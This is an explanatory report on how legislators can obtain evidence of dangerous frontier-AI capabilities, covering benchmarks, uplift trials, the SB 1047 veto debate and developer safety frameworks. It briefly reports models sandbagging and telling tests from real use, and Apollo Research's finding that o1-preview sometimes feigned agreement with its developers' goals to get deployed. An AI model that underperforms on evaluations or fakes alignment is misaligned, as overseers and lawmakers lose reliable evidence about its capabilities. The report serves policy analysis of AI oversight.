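# The evidence dilemma for legislators regulating dangerous AI capabilities

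## Why lawmakers need evidence of capability before there is evidence of harm

The evidence dilemma in regulating artificial intelligence is that lawmakers who act on limited evidence may write useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for better evidence may get it too late. The dilemma is sharpest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and for a few severe harms that people might cause with them, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a country's infrastructure. There are no past cases of the worst of these harms, so a legislature that waited for one before acting would be too late to prevent it. Lawmakers can get evidence of dangerous capability beforehand, meaning evidence that a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Most of that evidence comes from tests that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind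 run on their own models.

### The dilemma and its older form

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, sets out the dilemma in full. It is a review of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report warns that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities jump suddenly. As a partial solution, it points to arrangements that tie action to evidence. Some trigger safeguards when new signs of risk appear, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both kinds depend on test results.

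The evidence dilemma affected the International AI Safety Report itself before it was published. The text was finished on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added a note about the results, including one breakthrough that he had thought out of reach until recently. There was still no public information about what o3 could do outside the tests.

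A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, restated the dilemma with more emphasis on the quality of the evidence, which they describe as slow to emerge and hard to assess. Their main addition is the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in use. They give three reasons for this gap. First, many tests fail to measure the skill they are meant to measure, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, a model can score well and still behave badly. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as their more reliable counterparts. Third,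 no set of tests covers every way of using a general-purpose system.

Test scores can mislead lawmakers in either direction. They often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test items. But models can also do worse in a test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. Marking every score down would not correct for scores that are already too low.

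The dilemma is older than AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, when society can still steer it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people cite the dilemma but few engage with Collingridge's answer to it. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can correct later, rather than waiting for better forecasts, and keeping several technical options open so that no single one becomes indispensable.

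Control of new technologies has since worked better than the starkest reading of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, reports that control has worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understood. It has worked worst with, among other things, diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. Frontier AI has something of both, because scientists understand well how a pathogen spreads, but the capability that might help someone make one comes bundled with thousands of harmless ones. Frontier AI also differs from Collingridge's case in a way that matters more for legislation. He assumed that nobody has the knowledge early on, but the developer of a frontier model often has part of it before release, when lawmakers do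 not.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, are the cheapest evidence of capability. They make models easy to compare, and they produced the first alarming results in biology. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a score is good evidence that the model contains the knowledge, but it doesn't account for the person asking, the laboratory or the materials. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it also no longer distinguishes between them.

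An uplift study measures how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with a model than with the other tools they have. Two studies published in February 2026 used models of roughly the same generation but had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, all to be done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They compared work done with language models to work done with the internet alone. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not using the models' full capability.

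*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory that tested whether language models help novices with biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

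With only nine successes in all, the trial had little power to detect a difference in completion. Its result therefore does not prove that the models were harmless. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a pooled analysis put the likely effect on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

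The finding that LLMs did not uplift novices in the lab also became outdated quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models can remove that barrier, and the paper found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Many people had attributed the poor results to a lack of tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that come only with practice. If that were the whole explanation, the barrier might last for years.

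A legislator who hears that a model "provides uplift", or does not, has to ask on what task and for whom. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing figures from written tests with those from laboratory trials. It also distinguishes between the kinds of actors who might misuse a model. Lone actors gain information but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. A state may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but a small gain could matter more in its hands.

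The choice of baseline also matters. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing technology, and the two February studies measured something close to it by giving the comparison group the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses another model as the baseline. Its trial tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that one result was a large outlier and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, but still concluded that neither model offers material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial this small can miss real uplift. Comparing each new model only with the last one released can also make every increase in risk look small while the total keeps growing.

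In a red-team test, people or automated systems play the attacker and search for ways to make a model do harm. If they succeed, they have shown that at least one way exists. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

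Outside evaluation can use any of these methods. What it adds is independence, so its worth depends on how much the outsiders may see.

Finally, incident reports record cases in which AI has caused harm, and are the only direct evidence of harm listed here. They can reveal failures that no tester thought of, and a run of small incidents may be a sign that a large one is coming. But a catastrophe can't be reported until it has happened, and even then it may be hard to trace the harm to a particular model.

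### Why developers hold most of it

Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests. They also have unreleased models, sometimes more capable than anything outsiders can use. Outsiders cannot learn the same things by building a leading model themselves, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Bengio and colleagues, that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

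Companies may withhold information for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or the security of a model, or to hide bad practice, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Commercial incentives can also discourage companies from producing evidence in the first place. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Governments withhold information too. Bengio noted in 2025 that a full assessment of biological and chemical risk was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified.

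Outside evaluators work within limits that the developer sets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that their access depends on the developer's discretion and is often "black-box", meaning they can send questions and read answers but cannot look inside the model. Some obstacles are mundane, such as tight caps on the number of questions or an update during a test that makes the earlier results useless. Short deadlines and limited technical information also raise the risk of false negatives, in which a test misses a capability the model has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives this risk as a main reason to expand access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, so they find it hard to judge whether the safeguards inside a company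 work.

### What proportionality asks for

Proportionality requires that a rule suit its aim, burden people no more than necessary, and do enough good to justify that burden. European courts apply it as a legal test, while in American legislatures it mostly takes the form of objections to a bill. In either setting, a lawmaker who wants to regulate frontier models cannot meet this requirement without facts about what those models can do.

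To be suitable, a rule must serve its aim. It cannot do so if there is no risk to reduce, and it does so badly if the risk arises in a way the rule doesn't address. For example, a bill requiring developers to block dangerous biological advice would prevent little if novices fail in the laboratory for lack of practice, because the advice wasn't enabling them to succeed anyway. The bill would serve a purpose if they fail because the advice is wrong, and the advice is improving. The wet-lab trial and its reanalysis address this question of why novices fail.

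Whether a rule burdens people more than needed depends largely on which models carry the risk. Some laws pick out models by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Lawmakers who know which models have the dangerous capability can exempt the others.

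The benefit of a strict rule, when weighed against its burdens, is the harm it would prevent that a lighter measure would not. For example, a lighter measure might be to control the materials needed for a biological attack. Those controls would be enough if an AI model could provide only general knowledge, but less effective if it could help someone get around them.

### An illustrative calculation

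A small calculation shows what a test result is worth to a lawmaker. The numbers are illustrative; nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the expected loss is 100, in whatever unit. A rule would cost 1 and halve that loss, so it would save 50 if the capability exists and nothing otherwise. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than its cost, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test. It would pass only if the probability exceeded 2%.

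Suppose a test detects the capability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 10 have the capability and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 that do not have it. A positive result raises the probability to 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%, and the expected benefit of the rule to about 3.7, which is more than its cost. A negative result lowers the probability to 2 out of 893, or about 0.2%, and the expected benefit falls further below the cost than it was before the test. Although 99 of the 107 alarms are false, the rule is still worth having after an alarm because the loss it guards against is so much larger than its cost.

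The value of seeing the test result is the lawmaker's expected gain when deciding with it minus the expected gain when deciding without it. Without the result, the lawmaker passes no rule and gains nothing. With it, the lawmaker passes the rule in the 10.7% of cases where the test is positive, for an average net gain of about 2.74, so the value of the result is about 0.29 (0.107 × 2.74). The table varies the test and the size of the loss. Its middle columns give the rule's expected benefit, which must exceed 1 for the rule to be worth passing.

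| Case | No test | Positive result | Negative result | Value of seeing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 100; detects 80%, false alarms 10% | 0.5: no rule | 3.7: rule | 0.1: no rule | 0.29 |
| Same, but detects only 40% | 0.5: no rule | 1.9: rule | 0.3: no rule | 0.10 |
| Same, but detects 50%, false alarms 30% | 0.5: no rule | 0.8: no rule | 0.4: no rule | 0 |
| Loss 300, original test | 1.5: rule | 11.2: rule | 0.3: no rule | 0.59 |
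| Loss 1,000, original test | 5: rule | 37.4: rule | 1.1: rule | 0 |

Poor access or sandbagging might halve the detection rate, which would remove about two-thirds of the test's value. With a 50% detection rate and a 30% false alarm rate, the test is worthless because even a positive result leaves the probability under 2%.

If the loss is larger, at 300, the lawmaker would pass the rule without a test, but testing is still useful because a negative result would let the lawmaker drop a rule that is unnecessary for that model. At 1,000, the lawmaker would pass the rule whatever the test showed. Someone who believes the loss is that large therefore has no reason to wait for the test, though a person who puts it at 100 has good reason to. As a result, people who disagree about the stakes will also disagree about how much evidence to demand, as they did over California's SB 1047 in 2024.

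The first row also applies to evidence-generating rules, whose main effect is to produce information for later decisions, such as a duty to publish test results. If such a duty gave lawmakers this one result and cost less than 0.29, it would be worth passing even though the substantive rule, on present knowledge, is not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) made a similar argument without the arithmetic, using the evidence dilemma to support public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. All of this assumes that the result reaches lawmakers. If the developer runs the test and keeps the result private, lawmakers' estimate stays at 1% and the substantive rule is not worth passing, whatever the test showed, unless they infer something from the developer's silence.

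## 2024 to early 2025: The SB 1047 veto and the dispute over how much evidence is enough

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for dangerous capabilities and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No catastrophe of the kind the bill addressed had yet occurred, and few people on either side said they wanted to wait for one. The two sides disagreed about what besides a catastrophe could count as evidence, and about whether limited evidence was a reason to delay regulation.

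### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some costly modified versions of them. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

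Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down the training run and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for unreasonable risk and when it would order a shutdown. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the state's Attorney General could have asked for the full text.

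Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model or used it in these ways.

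Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance with the bill every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

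SB 1047 therefore combined a restriction with an evidence-generating rule. Within 30 days of releasing a model, a developer would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement that included the outcome of its capability assessment, even if it had published nothing. The bill also applied a version of the marginal risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. But it did not define "unreasonable risk", so developers, and eventually courts, would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

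Supporters thought the bill was modest. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it created no licensing regime. Opponents included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, which called the requirements premature in its letter to Newsom, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

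### What developers and researchers had published by then

The bill cited no test results. Its findings say only that future AI "may" have the potential to help create weapons of mass destruction. Some evidence did exist. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes two early examples. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots took an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain protocols for making them.

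Neither example made a strong case for SB 1047. The drug-design system was a specialized tool, not a frontier model, and the bill would not have covered it. The committee's account of the classroom exercise does not compare the students' results with what they could have found through a search engine, and nobody in the exercise tried to make anything.

More relevant evidence arrived on 12 September, 17 days before the veto, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, and published their test results in the *o1 System Card*. OpenAI rated both models a "medium" risk for biological threats because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It considered the danger limited, since such experts already know a great deal, but said the capability might be an early sign of what was coming. According to *OpenAI's CBRN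 tests seem unclear*, a blog post published the following month, OpenAI had found that o1-preview, unlike its predecessors, was significantly more useful to trained experts than Google was, and had rated GPT-4o only "low".

OpenAI also said that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The blog post correctly objects that a test on experts doesn't show what a novice could do. The laboratory trial with novices did not report results until February 2026.

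In cybersecurity the results were much less alarming. OpenAI gave a near-final version of o1-preview hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, and it solved 26.7% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 2.5% at professional level. The final version solved 43.0%, none and 7.3% respectively, so a test finished shortly before release had understated the released model's hacking ability.

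The system card also included findings from outsiders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o1-preview a goal and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes pretended to share the developers' goal so that they would deploy it. Apollo believed o1-preview could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but acknowledged that its tests were not designed to rule that out. METR had about six days to test o1-preview. The model did no better than the best public model on METR's tests of autonomy, but METR could not confidently say how capable it might be with more work.

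Together, this was fair evidence that dangerous capabilities were growing but poor evidence that any model could yet cause a critical harm. Whether it was enough to justify regulation depended on which of the two a lawmaker wanted shown.

### What Newsom asked for

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener on timing, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He said that California must adopt safety protocols, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

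Newsom did not define the phrase. Since a trajectory is a course over time, the natural reading is that he wanted to know how fast capabilities were growing and where they were heading. That is evidence of capability rather than harm, and a governor can act on it before anyone is hurt. On this reading his message is consistent, although many people have taken it as a demand for proof of damage. But he did not say how steep the trajectory would have to be, and he did not mention the o1 results, which showed a small part of such a trajectory in the rise from "low" to "medium".

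In a statement on the day of the veto, quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom said he would work on such an analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. Developers held most of the data for it, and SB 1047 would have obliged them to collect it in a form that others could check. By vetoing the whole bill, Newsom also gave up the parts that would have generated evidence. He could still hope to get the information from voluntary testing or from a narrower law, and he signed such a law a year later.

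He also objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to cover, because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous and the public might feel falsely secure. The drug-design experiment supports his point about smaller models. The bill allowed a state agency to revise the computing threshold from 2027 but kept the $100 million minimum, so cheap models would have stayed outside it. But the danger from smaller models is a reason to extend the bill's rules to them, and the veto kept those rules from applying to any model.

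Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. That criticism fits harms such as biased loan decisions, where the risk depends on how the system is used. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because the danger depends on what the model can do for anyone with access, whatever its ordinary customers use it for.

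In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". But the release's support for that claim is mostly expert opinion, including a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Expert concern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show lawmakers what any model can do.

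### The case for a high standard

One of the bill's most effective critics was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, but ample evidence of harms such as discrimination. In the worst cases, however, waiting for evidence of harm would mean acting too late. Her stronger objection was that the bill made liability depend on whether a model could cause critical harm, when no standardized evaluation let a developer establish this with confidence. A developer could therefore test in good faith and still not know whether it was complying.

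Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the broader case in December. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argues that existing law already applies to AI, as it does to every other computer system, and that governments should depart from it only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Casado thinks regulators who act earlier will waste effort on the wrong problems and may weaken security, as he thinks they did when they tried to put backdoors into encryption. He cites two false alarms. Many people said that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Many also expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example.

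The past false alarms are a good reason to discount confident predictions of disaster. They are weaker evidence about the next model, because GPT-2 could not do the things that people later worried about. Casado also defines "marginal risk" unusually strictly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Under that definition, nobody can show a marginal risk without first establishing that new regulation is needed. Three months after OpenAI reported that o1-preview helped experts more than a search engine did, he described the discussion of marginal risk as still hypothetical. OpenAI's finding was limited, but it was the kind of comparison he was asking for.

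At a conference reported by Fortune (2024), Casado said that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased, and that he should have been one voice in the SB 1047 debate but had ended up driving it. He hoped academics would inform policymakers in future. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who was on stage with him, is one of 17 academics behind the statement he cites as support.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), published five days before the veto, takes a more careful position than Casado's. It argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Lighter rules would need less evidence. The paper favors more transparency, a possible registry of capable models, reports of adverse events, and laboratory tests that would give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Bommasani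 and colleagues expect significantly riskier models in the near future.

A sliding standard makes sense because the probability of danger needed to justify a rule rises with the rule's cost. In the previous section's calculation, with a loss of 100, a rule that cost 1 was worth passing once the probability of danger exceeded 2%. The threshold would be 20% if the same rule cost 10, and 0.2% if it cost 0.1. A rule that is hard to repeal costs more than one that lawmakers can correct later, so it needs a higher probability.

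But the academics' standard does not depend on the size of the loss. If the loss is 1,000, the rule that costs 10 again needs a probability of only 2% to be justified. Their statement therefore leaves out the main argument of SB 1047's supporters, who mostly thought the possible losses were enormous.

The academics' most constructive idea was a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability, to policy responses agreed in advance. The AI policy publication Transformer noted that this closely resembled the "if-then commitments" that several developers had already promised to make, under which a model that reaches a given capability must have certain safeguards. It argued that SB 1047 would have required companies to write and keep such commitments without dictating their contents. This is true of the bill's safety protocols, but its ban on unreasonable risk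 went further because it applied regardless of what a company had promised.

### The reply: the evidence is biased, so require more of it

In February 2025, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell gave the fullest answer in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they apply a high standard to the evidence that happens to exist.

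Companies disclose selectively. After Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler prejudice remains in its associations. A good record can also mislead when failures are rare and sudden. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

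Casper and colleagues also point to industry's role in AI research, noting that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

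These biases are plausible, but not all of them make AI look safer than it is. Benchmark scores often overstate what a model can do in practice, and a company may gain from making its product sound powerful. The argument supports caution about the existing evidence more than it supports a particular estimate of the risk.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it has to gain from requiring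 information.

For this reason, they also defend the computing-power thresholds that Newsom disliked. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, and a ban based on it might cover the wrong models. But if the rule only requires developers to register a model, a badly placed threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such rules. Most are duties to document something, such as a model's basic features or the developer's risk assessments, security or use of computing power. Others would create government institutes, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, or let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. They then scored seven jurisdictions on each objective as of February 2025. The table adds up the scores.

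| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, home to many of the leading AI researchers, each met only one objective, which was to have a government institute. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers. The scores cover only the rules as written, and in the EU, officials and experts were still drafting the code of practice that would specify what developers had to do.

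At least eight of the 15 objectives have a close counterpart in SB 1047: risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, shutdown procedures, public documents with redactions, whistleblower protection, incident reports and the comparison with other developers in court. Those provisions would have been much easier to defend on the evidence available in September 2024 than the bill's ban.

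Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. The first is that it would burden developers, to which they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to the most demanding items. The second is that it would lead to heavier regulation. They argue that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information.

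The second answer overlooks the courts, which developers have to fear as well as legislatures. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, and they cite a case that Ford lost partly because of what its own staff had written down. They see this as an argument for mandatory records, since companies will otherwise avoid making them. It is a good argument, but it also means that some process rules, such as a duty to document, can restrict a developer without any further law, because a written finding of danger makes it legally risky to release the model.

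### How well the tobacco analogy fits

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares the call for evidence with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once ran against regulation. Those companies funded research that cast doubt on the harm, then cited the doubt as a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues present three quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask the reader to guess their origin. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress against SB 1047.

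That exercise cannot show whether someone is stalling, because a person who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will use the same words. The comparison has to rest on what the companies know and what they do with that knowledge.

In some respects it holds up well. AI developers have information that regulators lack, they pay for much of the research, and several of them opposed the bill. According to *A delicate balance*, the law firm Linklaters' account of the veto, OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Casper and colleagues also found that the September 2024 statement did not disclose company ties held by five of the 17 academics behind it. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Readers should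 have been told about these ties, but the ties do not refute the argument, and the transparency measures in the statement would have applied to companies like these.

The analogy fails on concealment, because tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking, whereas OpenAI published its o1 findings while Newsom was deciding whether to sign a bill the company opposed. No tobacco company facing regulation volunteered that its newest cigarette was riskier than the last. Hiscott accepts that AI leaders often publicize the dangers of their own products, but suggests cynically that they do so because regulators may let them shape their own oversight if they seem to be the only people who understand the problem. That may be true of some of them, but it would still be a different strategy from denial and would call for a different response. Regulators would need independent testing to find out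 whether developers are exaggerating.

The evidence was also weaker than it had been for tobacco. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so demanding more was a way of ignoring it, whereas in 2024 nobody knew whether a chatbot could help a novice make a virus. Later trials gave mixed results, which suggests that the calls for more research were reasonable.

A better historical parallel may be the early work on the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues mention only in passing. Scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it, and their prediction led people to look for it. Lawmakers at that stage have some theory, a few measurements and no victims yet, and California was in a similar position.

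The tobacco comparison holds only in that OpenAI controlled the evidence. It chose to publish its findings, and it decided what to test and how long METR could have the model. No American law stopped it from publishing less the next time.

### Agreement on disclosure, disagreement on restriction

The two camps had never been entirely separate, and by the middle of 2025 they had moved much closer together. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper had both worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Casper's paper thanks Bommasani and Song for discussions. On 31 July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including most of the signatories of the September 2024 statement, published an article in *Science* about how policy can produce evidence as well as use it.

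In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the article, Bommasani said the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence, and acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation in the past. The article cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples. It also lists its authors' ties to companies.

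Its recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 objectives. It recommends that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks, and that outsiders test models before release and publish the results, along with how much time and access they had. It also recommends that governments track harms after release and give legal protection to researchers who probe models in good faith. In 2024 the same group had listed many questions about transparency that needed further study, but now it recommended that governments require major companies to disclose information to the public as well as to officials. The group had also become less strict about what counts as evidence. Bommasani pointed out that economic policy often relies on forecasts, where medical researchers would want a randomized trial. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from the working group that Newsom appointed after the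 veto, had likewise accepted modeling, simulations and adversarial testing alongside observed harm.

Some differences over disclosure remained. The *Science* article would encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would require it. The article also warns against relying too heavily on computing power to decide who must comply. A legislature could settle these differences of degree by compromise.

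Compromise is harder on restrictive rules because someone has to bear the consequences when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. Under a high standard of evidence for restrictive laws, the developer can release the model and the public bears the risk. If the developer must first show that the model is safe, it may lose months of revenue over a danger that does not exist. Bommasani and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. Casper and colleagues say only that ignorance does not always justify waiting, and do not say when waiting stops being justified. Andreessen Horowitz has kept its position, repeating in its podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that any new law should be based on evidence and define the marginal risk it addresses.

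With an if-then rule, a legislature could pass a restriction early and have it take effect only when a test showed danger. Transformer favored such rules because lawmakers who waited for the danger to appear and then took two years to legislate might be too late. SB 1047's ban was already a rule of this kind, since it applied only to a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It still drew the same objection as an outright restriction would have, because critics did not trust the tests that would trigger it. Even Transformer thought it premature to write particular triggers into law, as nobody yet knew which capabilities to look for or how to test for them reliably.

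Legislators writing an if-then rule still have to decide what happens when the test is inconclusive. In September 2024, OpenAI could not show that o1-preview was useless to a novice, and no one else could show that it was useful. On the same evidence, a rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed the model's release, while a rule requiring proof of safety would have blocked it.

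## 2025 to 2026: Developers report that their models may have reached dangerous thresholds

Anthropic had already adopted a policy of applying stronger safeguards to a model unless it can show that the model does not need them, so an inconclusive test leads to stronger safeguards. The company first acted on this policy in May 2025, and over the next 16 months OpenAI made similar decisions about biological weapons and then about hacking. In 2024 the evidence available to legislators was mostly forecasts and early warnings. Now the companies they hoped to regulate were saying publicly that particular models might have crossed a dangerous threshold.

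### How a threshold activation works

A developer's safety framework is its written policy on severe risks. It sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. One threshold for the next level, ASL-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

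In February 2025 Anthropic described a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the model's system card, the document published with it to report its tests and risks. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants from outside Anthropic averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model.

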